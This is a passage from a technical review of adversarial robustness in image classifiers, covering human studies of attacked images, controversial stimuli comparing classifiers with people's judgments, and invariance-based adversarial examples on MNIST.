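| Invalid for other reasons | about 443 | 17% |

A strong attack on a discriminative classifier can produce images that people put in the same wrong class as the classifier, even when the attack has a budget of eight brightness steps and people have no time limit. In one example, an attacked image of a horse looks like a dog. Such deceptive images are uncommon, making up less than 3% of the test set. On average, each person still gave the original label to about 64% of the images that had fooled the classifier.

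#### Rescoring the classifier

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark. The classifier's score then rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, because its 7,371 correct answers are now divided by 9,273 images. Their estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%.

The estimate of human performance assumes that people would correctly label every attacked image that the classifier got right, but nobody tested this assumption. The attacked images were also designed to fool the classifier, so, as Bartoldson and colleagues note, the estimate doesn't measure how well people would do against images designed to fool people.

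The correction can only help the classifier, because the labellers looked only at its mistakes. Some of the 7,371 images that it classified "correctly" might also look like another class to people, and those would count as mistakes under the human label.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted formulas that predict how robustness improves with more training. The predicted robustness levels off near 90% even with unlimited computation, which they note is close to their 90.46% estimate for people. The match is suggestive, but a more robust classifier would fail on different images, and people might find those harder or easier.

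#### How solid are the 11%?

The panel was very small, which the published paper lists as a limitation, and its members knew what the study was about. The team put some of the images in an online quiz so that others could try them. GPT-4's answers depend somewhat on the prompt. In a preliminary test, telling it that some images might have been attacked improved its accuracy by about 5%.

The classifier gets 6.32% of clean images wrong, so about 632 of the 2,629 images needed no attack. People may also find some of these hard to classify. If none of the deceptive images came from this group, they would make up 14% of the roughly 1,997 images that the attack flipped. If many did, the share would be below 11%. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean images, so the attack clearly made a difference overall.

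The rule for valid images also favours the original label. Suppose an attack makes a horse ambiguous, so that each of the four labellers is equally likely to answer "horse" or "dog". There is a 69% chance that at least two will answer "horse", which makes the image count as valid. The 1,902 valid images may therefore include many ambiguous ones. An image can even count as valid if two people agree with the classifier, as long as the third confidently gives the original label.

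Finally, the study doesn't compare the robust classifier with an ordinary network, so we can't tell from the labels whether people were confused because the classifier was robust or because small, blurry photographs are easy to spoil.

#### Is this still the best classifier?

In 2026, RobustBench still ranked this classifier first on CIFAR-10 for L-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255. *MeanSparse* (2024) modified the same network and reached 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a different attack reduced this to 73.10%, which puts it second. The classifier may still rank first partly because there are no newer entries. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the 98 robust models in this category all date from 2018 to 2024.

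### Steering people's answers with robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared robust networks with an ordinary one. All had the same architecture and differed only in whether, and how strongly, they were adversarially trained. The researchers attacked each network and showed the resulting images to 119 people on Mechanical Turk. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and people then chose one of nine animal categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

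In the main results, attacks could change an image by an L2 distance of at most 30. A change of 30 spread evenly over the image moves each colour value by about 20 of 255 brightness steps. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart at this image size, and people can still recognise the object in a photograph after random noise of size 30 is added.

Attacks on the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. After attacks on the most effective robust network, trained with an L2 budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. In a separate experiment, the attacker chose a target category for each image, and people picked that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing.

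Any trace of the target category might also have been enough to make people choose it. To check this, Gaziv and colleagues blended each photograph with a real one from the target category, within the same perturbation budget. This had no measurable effect on people's answers. The attack on the robust network apparently suggests a dog much more efficiently than blending in a photograph of one.

Disruption was similar at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the effect doesn't depend on a very brief look. Attacks on networks trained against L-infinity perturbations steered people much less well than attacks on networks trained against L2 perturbations. An L2 training budget of 1 also worked less well than 3, but raising the budget to 10 brought no further gain.

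People were still less sensitive than the networks. They needed about twice as large a change as a second robust network, which had the same kind of training but wasn't used to create the attack. Over a range of sizes, attacks on a robust network therefore often change its label but not what people see.

The 60% is a share of answers, not of images with an agreed label, and some images had only two raters. People also had to choose one of the nine animals even if they couldn't recognise anything. This matters most for attacks that started from random noise, where people chose the target 70% of the time. Gaziv and colleagues say these images were often unconvincing for some categories. A high score in a forced choice therefore doesn't mean people would have named the animal unprompted.

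### A brief glimpse is easier to influence

Even attacks on networks without adversarial training can influence people, but the evidence suggests a weaker effect. Elsayed and colleagues computed image changes to fool ten ImageNet networks at once. They gave each network an extra layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 brightness steps, four times the limit in the CIFAR-10 study.

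Thirty-eight people saw each image for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that cut short further processing. They then chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. Some images were clean, some had the attack's changes, and some had the same changes flipped upside down. The flipped changes degrade the image about as much but no longer fit the object.

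Elsayed and colleagues compared each person's accuracy separately for the three pairs of classes, which gave 91 comparisons. Accuracy was lower on attacked images than on clean ones in 69 comparisons, and lower than on images with the changes flipped in 61. The comparison with flipped changes is more informative because it shows that the changes did more than make the images harder to see. These counts measure how consistent the effect was but not how large it was.

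In another condition, neither answer was correct. People might see an airplane changed toward "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. Here the changes could be up to 40 steps. People chose the target more than half the time for all three pairs, and the differences were statistically significant. When the researchers split the answers by speed, the bias was significant only for the quick ones.

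According to Elsayed and colleagues, people with unlimited time generally still see the original object in these images. By that standard the attacks aren't semantically meaningful, even though they shift perception in the intended direction. Gaziv and colleagues got a strikingly different result with changes that were no larger. The biggest difference between the studies was the networks that the attacks had to fool.

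The number of networks an attack has to fool may matter too. In an informal test on one photograph of a cat, attacks that had to fool fewer networks produced changes that looked less like a dog. This result and the black-box results in the capsule study both fit the idea that features shared by many classifiers are more likely to be ones that people use.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have used these methods to study vision. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that people will disagree about images on the boundary between two of a network's classes, and uses such images to get different answers from different people. The hypothesis can't hold for every boundary image, because a minimal attack on an ordinary network also produces an image on a boundary, and people usually see no change in it. *Noninvasive precision modulation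 of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) extends the approach from people's answers to activity in the visual cortex of other primates.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, warn against inferring too much from such results. An attack on a network can influence people if the network and people rely on some of the same features, even if their boundaries between classes differ. In their experiment, which uses images on which robust networks disagree with one another, the networks match people much less closely than the attack results suggest.

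### How does this compare with generative classifiers?

Attacks on robust discriminative classifiers can also be semantically meaningful, and for photographs the evidence for this is better than it is for generative classifiers. Zimmermann and colleagues' score-based generative classifier, for example, misclassified every attacked CIFAR-10 image, even though the changes were almost certainly too small to alter most of the objects.

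In both kinds of classifier, the gradient can point toward visible features of another class. In ABS, this follows from how the model scores images. Adversarial training only rewards a stable label, but it often produces similar gradients. How meaningful they are varies with the dataset, the norm and the training budget.

It is tempting to compare the 11% for the robust CIFAR-10 network with the 69.7% from the capsule study and conclude that capsule networks are far closer to human perception. The two studies differ in nearly every respect that affects the result:

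| | Bartoldson and colleagues | Capsule study |
|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR-10 photographs | SVHN house numbers |
| L-infinity budget | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| Images counted | Every image the classifier got wrong | Black-box attacks that fooled the classifier and passed its three checks |
| Labellers | Three researchers and GPT-4 | Five paid outsiders per image |
| What counts as a match | Most people share the classifier's error, and the image is invalid | People choose the target class, but how the answers were combined is unclear |
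| Result | 11% | 69.7% |

Most of these differences favour the capsule network, especially the larger budget on easily redrawn digits and the filtering by the three checks. As a share of all attempts, the capsule network's figure falls to at most 26%, and the robust network's falls to about 3% of the test images. The budgets and images still differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the classifiers.

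## When two classifiers disagree, whose answer do people share?

An attack on one classifier shows whether the change that fools it also affects people. To compare two classifiers with human perception, researchers can create an image on which the classifiers confidently disagree and ask people what they see. For example, classifier A might label the image 7 while classifier B labels it 3. If most people answer 7, A was closer to human perception on that image. If people see neither digit, or both, both classifiers were wrong.

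Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) introduced this method in *Controversial stimuli*, their name for such images. Ordinary test images are of little use here because good classifiers label nearly all of them correctly, whatever features the classifiers rely on.

### Making the image

The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise a score. For the example above, the score of an image x is

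min { p_A(7|x), 1 − p_A(3|x), p_B(3|x), 1 − p_B(7|x) }

The minimum is high only if all four terms are high. Suppose A gives the 7 a probability of 0.95 and the 3 a probability of 0.10, while B gives the 3 a probability of 0.90 and the 7 a probability of 0.20. The four terms are then 0.95, 0.90 (1 − 0.10), 0.90 and 0.80 (1 − 0.20), so the score is 0.80. If B gave the 7 a probability of 0.60 instead, the last term would fall to 0.40 and so would the score, because B would no longer clearly reject the 7.

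People can see two digits in an image, or none, so Golan and colleagues gave every classifier ten separate outputs, one per digit, that don't have to add up to 1. This affects the classifier's confidence but not which digit it ranks highest. With a softmax, the second and fourth terms would be unnecessary, because a classifier that assigns 95% to a 7 can assign at most 5% to a 3.

The score doesn't include the correct label. An ordinary attack requires one, and researchers usually assume that the source label still applies. Here, A and B give incompatible answers, so at least one must be wrong however one defines the right answer. Researchers need people's judgement only once, when the image is finished, and they don't need a perturbation budget.

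Golan and colleagues regard adversarial examples as a special case of controversial stimuli, in which a classifier disagrees with whatever defines the true label. But an image that fools both classifiers in the same way isn't controversial, so the method can't find mistakes that all the tested classifiers share.

Starting from noise ensures that any digit people recognise comes from the classifiers. It also makes a failed search obvious, because if a classifier's gradients are misleading, the search never reaches a confident disagreement and produces no image. This matters for ABS, which has no simple gradient. For the digit classifiers, Golan and colleagues estimated all gradients by changing pixels and recording how the score changed. They tried up to five starting images and required a score of at least 0.75.

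A successful search could still be weak, though. Among the images that ABS confidently labels 7, it may have found only the easiest to find, which contain a real 7, and missed stranger ones.

### What the digits looked like

The first experiment compared nine MNIST classifiers. Two were generative, ABS and a kernel density estimator. The estimator stores the training images and gives a class a high likelihood if the new image is close to stored examples of that class. Six were discriminative, including two adversarially trained networks and a capsule network. The ninth used the same capsule network but scored each digit by how closely the network could reconstruct the image from that digit's capsule, rather than by the capsule's length.

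When both classifiers in a pair were discriminative, the images mostly looked meaningless to Golan and colleagues. One of these networks had also been trained on letters, scrambled digits and pieces of photographs to teach it what isn't a digit, but it still confidently detected digits in meaningless images. Only the network with L2 adversarial training produced traces of recognisable digits.

When a discriminative classifier disagreed with one that was generative or used the capsule reconstructions, the image was almost always a recognisable digit. It was also the digit that the generative or reconstruction-based classifier predicted.

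This agrees with Schott and colleagues' test that starts from noise. But the search optimizes for high confidence, so it doesn't show the smallest change to a real 4 that would flip ABS's label.

### Asking thirty people

Nine classifiers form 36 pairs. For each pair, the researchers chose 20 images with high scores, which gave 720 controversial images, and added 100 ordinary MNIST test images. Thirty people rated all 820. For each of the ten digits, they used a five-point scale from 0% to 100% to rate the probability that it was present. They could rate several digits highly or give every digit 0%.

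Each person thus gave 8,200 ratings, and each classifier also produced 8,200 probabilities. Golan and colleagues compared the two lists with the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √( Σ(h − h̄)² · Σ(m − m̄)² )

Here h is a person's rating for one digit in one image, m is the classifier's probability for the same digit and image, and h̄ and m̄ are their averages over the list. A correlation of 1 means the classifier's probabilities increase exactly linearly with the ratings, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The classifier's final score is its average correlation over the 30 people.

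#### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model of human vision couldn't reach a correlation of 1, because it gives one answer per image and people's answers differ. Golan and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best possible score given these differences.

For the lower bound, they correlate each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, then average these correlations. A perfect model should do at least as well, because the average of 29 people is an imperfect estimate of what people in general would answer.

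To find the upper bound, they search for the single list of 8,200 values that has the highest average correlation with all 30 people. No classifier can beat this list, because it was fitted to the same answers it has to predict. A classifier that scores below the lower bound is therefore missing something that people have in common, and disagreement between people can't explain its shortfall.

#### The scores

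| Classifier | All images | Controversial images | Ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| Capsule network, scored by reconstruction | 0.643 | 0.566 | 0.912 |
| Kernel density estimator | 0.632 | 0.621 | 0.675 |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 0.623 | 0.565 | 0.887 |
| Plain network, also trained on non-digits | 0.592 | 0.498 | 0.918 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.567 | 0.490 | 0.921 |
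| Capsule network, used normally | 0.541 | 0.439 | 0.921 |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 0.538 | 0.459 | 0.890 |
| Plain network | 0.516 | 0.434 | 0.919 |

ABS predicted people's ratings best overall, but all nine classifiers were significantly below the lower bound of the noise ceiling.

On ordinary digits, ABS did worse than every discriminative network. The problem must be mostly in its confidence rather than its labels, because ABS misclassifies 1.00% of the MNIST test digits, while the L-infinity network misclassifies 1.47% and still has a correlation of 0.890. When each digit has a separate output, ABS's confidence depends on how well it can reconstruct the image, so an unusual but clear 4 may get a low probability from ABS and 100% from people.

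The overall ranking therefore depends on the proportion of controversial images, which was 88% in the experiment. When Golan and colleagues simulated other proportions, ABS beat the discriminative classifiers only when the vast majority of the images were controversial.

#### Is it because ABS is generative?

Unlike the other classifiers, ABS also has a separate network for each digit. To test whether this explains its advantage, Golan and colleagues trained ten copies of the plain network, each to recognise one digit against all others. They then made new controversial images by pairing this classifier with ABS and with the single plain network. The images made with ABS looked like the digit it reported, while those made with the single plain network didn't resemble digits. So using one network per class isn't enough, though the researchers judged these images themselves. They also suspect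 that separate networks are a weakness of ABS, because the networks can't share what they learn about strokes.

They checked two other explanations for ABS's advantage in the same way. ABS also did better than classifiers built on features from a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and it kept its advantage when the search started from real digits instead of noise.

The two capsule classifiers are a closer comparison because they use the same trained network. Scoring digits by reconstruction instead of by capsule length raised the correlation with people's judgments on controversial images from 0.439 to 0.566. This suggests that comparing the image with a picture of each class itself brings a classifier's judgments closer to people's.

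Even a simple generative model can often agree with people. The kernel density estimator has no neural network and misclassifies 3.21% of the test digits, but it came second in matching people's answers on the controversial images. As with the nearest-neighbour classifier that Schott and colleagues attacked, measuring the distance to examples of each class seems to account for much of the effect on MNIST.

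### The same test on photographs

For CIFAR-10, Golan and colleagues compared seven classifiers. They left out ABS because it reportedly doesn't scale to these photographs, and included the hybrid Joint Energy Model instead. There were 420 controversial and 60 ordinary images. They ran the experiment twice, with 30 people and a new set of images each time, and the results were almost identical. These are the correlations for all 60 people together:

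| Classifier | All images | Controversial images | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Energy Model | 0.434 | 0.351 | 0.827 |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 0.387 | 0.340 | 0.696 |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 0.373 | 0.337 | 0.622 |
| VGG-16, first trained on ImageNet | 0.302 | 0.166 | 0.894 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.274 | 0.208 | 0.812 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.268 | 0.162 | 0.795 |
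| Kernel density estimator | 0.114 | 0.080 | 0.133 |

The Joint Energy Model matched people's judgments significantly better than all the other classifiers over the whole set, and unlike ABS, it stayed ahead for most mixtures of controversial and ordinary images. But on controversial images alone, it wasn't significantly better than the adversarially trained networks. Its overall lead over those networks came largely from ordinary photographs, on which VGG-16 did even better. All seven classifiers were again below the noise ceiling.

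The best evidence that generative training helps comes from comparing the Joint Energy Model with the Wide ResNet, which has the same architecture and training code but with the generative part switched off. The Wide ResNet's correlation on controversial images was 0.162, less than half that of the Joint Energy Model. However, some of the difference may arise because the Joint Energy Model, unlike the Wide ResNet, adjusts each image's representation in 20 steps before classifying it, to make the representation more likely under the model.

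The kernel density estimator, the only purely generative classifier in this experiment, came last. This isn't surprising, since it misclassifies 61% of ordinary photographs. For photographs, the experiment supports adding generative training to a discriminative network, but it doesn't test a purely generative classifier that works well.

The instructions may also have affected the answers. In pilot runs, some people rated every category 0% for any image that didn't look natural. The researchers therefore told participants that each image contained hints of at least one category, asked them to give such a category at least 25%, and offered a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognise. So a person who gave "cat" a positive rating might not have seen a cat without being told to look for something.

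In a 2026 Zuckerman Institute interview, *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte concludes from this work that human vision combines fast discriminative recognition with generative computations. The results fit this idea, but he also says his group usually finds that all its current models are wrong.

### Making sure people can recognise something

When two robust networks disagree about an image that looks like nothing to people, both are wrong, but their mistakes may not be very informative, because a discriminative network learns to tell cats from horses but isn't trained to tell either from noise. To compare where people and classifiers place the boundary between two classes, researchers need images that people see as one class or the other.

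*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* steered a diffusion model trained on handwritten digits toward images that two classifiers labelled differently or that were undecidable for one classifier. After excluding the 154 of 400 participants who failed attention checks, the researchers had 116,715 answers for 19,943 images. For close to 80% of the images, at least 80% of the answers were one or both of the two intended digits.

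An image counts as successfully ambiguous if each intended digit gets at least 10% of the answers. Each image got about six answers, so one person choosing the second digit is enough, and people weren't necessarily evenly divided. An ordinary network was bad at predicting which images people would disagree about. The rank correlation between the network's uncertainty and people's was only 0.08, though it rose to 0.74 after further training on people's answers.

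### Robust networks on ImageNet

Reznik and colleagues applied the idea to larger photographs using BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN learns to produce images by training against a second network, which learns to distinguish them from real photographs. BigGAN creates each image from 128 random numbers and a setting for the class.

To get an image that one classifier labels "lion" and another "garbage truck", the researchers mixed these two classes in BigGAN and searched for the random numbers and mixing weights that made both classifiers most confident. The search generated 22 images at a time, adjusted the numbers and weights toward those that produced better images, and stopped after at most 500 rounds. It didn't use gradients, so misleading gradients couldn't affect it.

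The four classifiers were ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L, all adversarially trained on ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. They form six pairs. With eight classes, including a lion, a frog, a race car and a container ship, there are 56 ways to assign two different classes to each pair. Three images for each pair and assignment made 1,008 in total.

Sixty people each judged 168 images, and every image got ten answers. They had no time limit, but had to choose between the two classes the classifiers had reported. They also said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

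On the images aimed at it, each classifier matched people's choices about as often as a coin toss:

| Classifier | Agreement with people | Signed-rank score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% | 0.102 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% | 0.148 |
| Swin-L | 49.3% | 0.074 |
| ViT-B | 48.6% | 0.021 |

People agreed with one another much more. For the lower bound of the noise ceiling, Reznik and colleagues predicted each person's choice from the majority of the other nine who had judged the image. This was right 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. (For the upper bound, the majority includes the person's own answer.)

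Unclear images can't explain the result. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the classifiers agreed with them between 45.3% and 54.5% of the time. Agreement was also close to 50% when people were certain of their answers, although people's majority answer matched those answers more than 92% of the time.

#### Did the design force this result?

For each image, one classifier's label is "lion", the other's is "garbage truck", and people can choose only between these, so each answer agrees with exactly one classifier. The two agreement rates for any pair therefore add up to 100%, and the average over all four classifiers must be 50%, which is exactly the average of the figures in the table.

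But this doesn't force each classifier to score near 50%. If ResNet-101 had matched people every time, it would have scored 100%. The other three would each have scored 0% against ResNet-101 and averaged 50% against each other, so their overall average would have been 33%. Reznik and colleagues checked this with simulated people who followed one classifier's preferences but disagreed with each other about as much as the real participants did. That classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

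The experiment could therefore have identified a classifier much closer to people than the others, but it didn't. The 50% score is weak evidence of how far the four are from human perception, because four equally good classifiers would also score 50% each. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022), which used the method to study how similar people find different faces, treats accuracy on such images as a way to compare models, not as an absolute measure of their quality.

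The stronger evidence against these classifiers is that the images exist. If a classifier separated lions from garbage trucks the way people do, any image the search found where another classifier confidently disagreed with it would be the other classifier's mistake. But each of the four was confidently wrong on about half the images aimed at it, including many that people found clear.

#### Taking confidence into account

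Counting matches gives a confident mistake the same weight as a narrow one. The signed-rank score in the table (short for signed-rank cosine similarity) corrects for this. It comes from *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022), which compared people's judgments of which of two sentences was more probable with those of language models.

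For each image, one of the two classes gets a plus sign and the other a minus sign. A person's answer is a number from 1 (a guess) to 3 (certain), with the sign of the class they chose. The classifier's answer is the difference between its scores for the two classes before the softmax. The score ranks all answers by absolute value and gives each rank the sign of its answer. It then multiplies the two signed ranks for each image, adds up the products and divides the sum by 1² + 2² + … + n², where n is the number of images.

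Suppose a person answers +3, +2 and −1 on three images, which gives signed ranks of 3, 2 and −1. A classifier with differences of +4.0, −0.5 and −2.0 has signed ranks of 3, −1 and −2. The score is

(3·3 − 2·1 + 1·2) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 9/14 ≈ 0.64

If the classifier's differences are −4.0, +0.5 and −2.0 instead, it still matches the person on two of three images. But its mistake is now on the image where both were most confident, and the score drops to −5/14 ≈ −0.36.

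On this measure, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L were slightly but significantly better than chance, and the other two weren't. Confidence thus carries a little information about which classifier is right, but all four were again far below the noise ceiling.

### Classifiers that weren't targeted

Each classifier did better on images made with the other three, where its agreement with people was between 64.6% and 72.0%. Much of the mismatch on the targeted images is therefore specific to the targeted classifier. This matters for the digit experiment too, because each classifier there was a target for only 160 of the 720 controversial images, so most of ABS's score comes from images that did not target it.

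Reznik and colleagues then tested 17 other adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench on all 1,008 images. None of these classifiers had been used to make the images, so the design did not fix their average agreement with people. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

The 81.3% is a fairer comparison for a single classifier than the noise ceiling, which was between 85.9% and 88.1% for these images. If nine out of ten people see a lion, the majority answer matches a person's answer 90% of the time, but two randomly chosen people agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). By this standard, too, the classifiers differ from people more than people differ from each other.

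Among the 17 classifiers, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with robustness (accuracy under attack), accuracy on clean images or size. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training keeps labels stable only for images close to natural photographs, and does not constrain the network's labels for images further away, such as those from BigGAN.

So a robust network can steer people's answers, as in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, without drawing the lines between classes where people do.

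### The missing generative classifier

All 21 classifiers in the ImageNet study are discriminative. A GAN generated the images but didn't classify them. Reznik and colleagues suggest that learning what images of each class look like might help where adversarial training gives no guidance. They cite the results for ABS and the Joint Energy Model, and the human-like errors of diffusion classifiers. They say it is an open question whether generative classifiers would match people better on ImageNet.

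Part of this would be easy to test. The images and people's answers already exist, so researchers could run a diffusion classifier on the 1,008 images and compare its rate of agreement with people to the 67.3% and 81.3%. Making new images aimed at the diffusion classifier would be a harder test but much slower, because one search can require up to 11,000 classifications and a diffusion classifier takes a long time on each.

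## Can a classifier with meaningful attacks ignore changes that people see?

Yes. Attacks on ABS often draw the beginnings of another digit, but someone can also redraw a digit so that people change their label while ABS keeps its own. Researchers call the result an invariance-based adversarial example. If C(x) is the classifier's label for an image, O(x) is the human label and x′ is the altered image, it differs from an ordinary adversarial example like this:

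| | Classifier | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial example | C(x′) ≠ C(x) | O(x′) = O(x) |
| Invariance-based adversarial example | C(x′) = C(x) | O(x′) ≠ O(x) |

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) argue in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that making a classifier robust to small changes that don't alter what people see can make it more likely to ignore changes that do. As an extreme example, they describe a classifier that labels every image a 4. It is perfectly robust because no attack can change its label, but it still outputs 4 after someone turns a 4 into a 9.

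### How a budget can force the mistake

The perturbation budget around an image of a 4 includes every image within distance ε of it. If people see a 4 in all of these images, a classifier can answer 4 for all of them and agree with people. If people see a 9 in some of them, a classifier that is robust within the whole budget must still answer 4 for those, so its robustness makes it wrong by people's standards.

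The same budget usually applies to every image, so it is hard to avoid making the classifier ignore some changes that people see. Suppose people stop seeing a 4 at a distance of 2 from a narrow 4 whose top is almost closed, but at a distance of 6 from a wide open one. A budget of 3 is harmless for the open 4, but it requires the classifier to label some images near the narrow one as 4s when people no longer see a 4. A budget of 1.5 is safe for both, but it leaves larger harmless changes to the open 4 untested. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others.

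### Redrawing a digit

To make such images, Jacobsen and colleagues looked for a small change that matters to people, without consulting any classifier. With an L0 budget, where only the number of changed pixels counts, their method turns an 8 into a 3 roughly like this:

1. Take the training images of other digits, and make copies that are slightly rotated, shifted, slanted or resized.
2. Find the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. Here it is a 3.
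3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and sort them into clusters.
4. Copy different combinations of these clusters from the 3 to the 8. One cluster may open the loops of the 8, while others only make a stroke longer or thicker.
5. Use a generative model to pick a combination that makes a convincing 3 without needless changes.

The last two steps halved the number of changed pixels on average, leaving a median of 25 out of 784.

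The simpler L-infinity version moves every pixel toward the other digit by at most 0.3, so a new white stroke reaches only 30% brightness and an old one fades only to 70%.

Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. Everyone agreed on the correct label for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% did for the other two. The altered digits came out as follows, counting a label as agreed if at least 70% of the people who saw the image chose it:

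| Budget | New label | Original label | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 48 | 34 | 18 |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 14 | 74 | 12 |

#### Why are there two success rates?

The same paper also gives success rates of 55% and 21%, without explaining why they differ from 48% and 14%. To test the classifiers, Jacobsen and colleagues divided the images by the most common answer, even if it fell short of 70%, which probably explains the difference. This rule would give a new label to some of the images without agreement, and the rates would be 55% and 21% if those were seven of the 18 L0 images and seven of the 12 L-infinity images.

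One classifier's reported score of 5% also supports this. The classifier got exactly one of the relabelled L-infinity images right, which is 5% if there were 21 images but 7% if there were 14. However, a 2020 paper by the same five researchers, Tramèr and colleagues, also reports 21% for this budget while describing a 70% rule. The safest estimate of the success rate is between 14% and 21%.

### How ABS did

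These are the shares of images on which each classifier agreed with people. For the altered digits, they cover only those that people had relabelled:

| Images | ABS | Binary ABS | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Relabelled, L0 | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| Relabelled, L-infinity | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When a classifier was wrong, it kept the original label, so ABS missed the change in 42% of the L0 images and in every L-infinity image.

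ABS did slightly better than the plain network, so it doesn't fit Jacobsen and colleagues' conclusion that more robust classifiers agree with people less often on such images. That conclusion may be true of some of the others they tested, including a network designed to withstand L0 attacks, which scored 38%. With about 55 images, the four-point difference between ABS and the plain network is only two images, and Binary ABS is only about four images behind the plain network. ABS therefore shares this weakness with ordinary networks, but the experiment doesn't show that the weakness is worse in ABS.

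The complete failure on L-infinity images makes sense for a classifier that compares images by squared pixel distance. Suppose a black-and-white 4 and a black-and-white 9 differ in 40 pixels. If each of those pixels in the 4 is moved 0.3 toward its value in the 9, the resulting image's squared distance is 40 × 0.3² = 3.6 from the 4 and 40 × 0.7² = 19.6 from the 9. A classifier that chooses between these two pictures will label the image a 4 for any per-pixel budget below 0.5. But people can apparently sometimes read the faint new strokes as part of the digit.

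For ABS this is only a rough explanation, because its decoders can draw grey strokes and other 4s and 9s. An attack designed for ABS can usually change the predicted label while changing each pixel by at most 0.3. ABS is therefore too sensitive to some changes within this limit and not sensitive enough to others.

#### Two digits that become the same input

The result for Binary ABS has a simpler cause. Adding strokes with a brightness of 0.45 can turn a bright 1 into a 4 that people can see, but thresholding at 0.5 turns those strokes black and leaves the original 1. The VAEs receive the same input as before, so no improvement to them could make the classifier detect the 4.

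Thresholding also undoes nearly every change within a budget of 0.3, which protects Binary ABS from L-infinity attacks but makes it miss the new digits.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute excessive invariance to overly robust features in the data. Whether a pixel is brighter than 0.5 seems to be one such feature. It is enough to classify ordinary digits, which have hardly any faint strokes, so a classifier can ignore everything fainter than 0.5 without losing accuracy on the training data or the usual test set.

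### A proof of robustness that guarantees mistakes

The classifiers in the experiments above could in principle have detected the new digits, but Tramèr and colleagues also tested an MNIST network that provably couldn't. For 87% of the test digits, there is a mathematical proof, called a certificate, that the network labels the digit correctly and that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel will alter the label.

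If someone redraws a certified 4 within that budget and people call it a 9, the network is certain to answer 4. The network agreed with people on only 60% of the digits altered by the automated method and 12% of those altered by hand. The hand-made changes had succeeded with people on 88% of digits, so the 12% is about what one would expect if the network kept its label almost every time. (These percentages seem to include digits that people didn't relabel, so they aren't comparable with the 58% for ABS.)

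The proof is sound, but the limit of 0.4 was meant to cover only changes that leave the digit the same, and on MNIST some changes within that limit alter the digit. A network with certificates for more digits would miss more of these changes.

### Could a better distance solve this?

Jacobsen and colleagues use a photograph of a tennis ball and a strawberry to show how badly L2 distance can fail to match what people see. Barely visible noise has an L2 size of 24.3, while removing the tennis ball changes the photograph by only 23.2. Any L2 limit that allows the noise therefore also allows removing the ball.

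An ideal distance would place the noisy photograph closer to the original than the photograph without the ball. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with people if, for any image, every image with the same human label is closer to it than every image with a different label. They prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

An aligned distance gives a perfect classifier, which stores one labelled example of each digit and assigns each new image the label of the closest example. If people see a 4 in the new image, the stored 4 must be closer than the other nine examples, so the label is always right. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images if the classifier assigns them the same label and 1 if it doesn't.

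This definition is demanding, since two 4s in completely different handwriting must be closer together than a 4 and a very similar 9. Setting a perturbation budget only requires a distance that works near each image. So the lemma shows that finding a perfect measure is not an easy way to avoid the problem of classification, but imperfect measures such as LPIPS can still be better than L2.

### Why ordinary attacks miss these errors

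An ordinary attack searches for changes that alter the classifier's label. Suppose ABS switches from 4 to 9 after a change of size 2.3 in one direction, and people find the image ambiguous at that point. In another direction, people switch after a change of size 3, but ABS switches only after 6. A minimal attack will find the change of 2.3, and researchers will rightly call it meaningful. The attack won't find the image at 3, because ABS's label hasn't changed there.

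The L0 images suggest that ABS does ignore some changes that people see. A median of 25 pixels were changed, each by more than 0.5, yet ABS often kept its label. Changing 25 pixels by that much gives an L2 distance of more than 2.5, which is larger than the median L2 attack on ABS.

Jacobsen and colleagues give an artificial example in which the error an attacker can find depends only on the starting point. Points lie on two nested spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. It measures the distance from the centre but leaves out 10 of the coordinates. On ordinary test points, it is almost always right.

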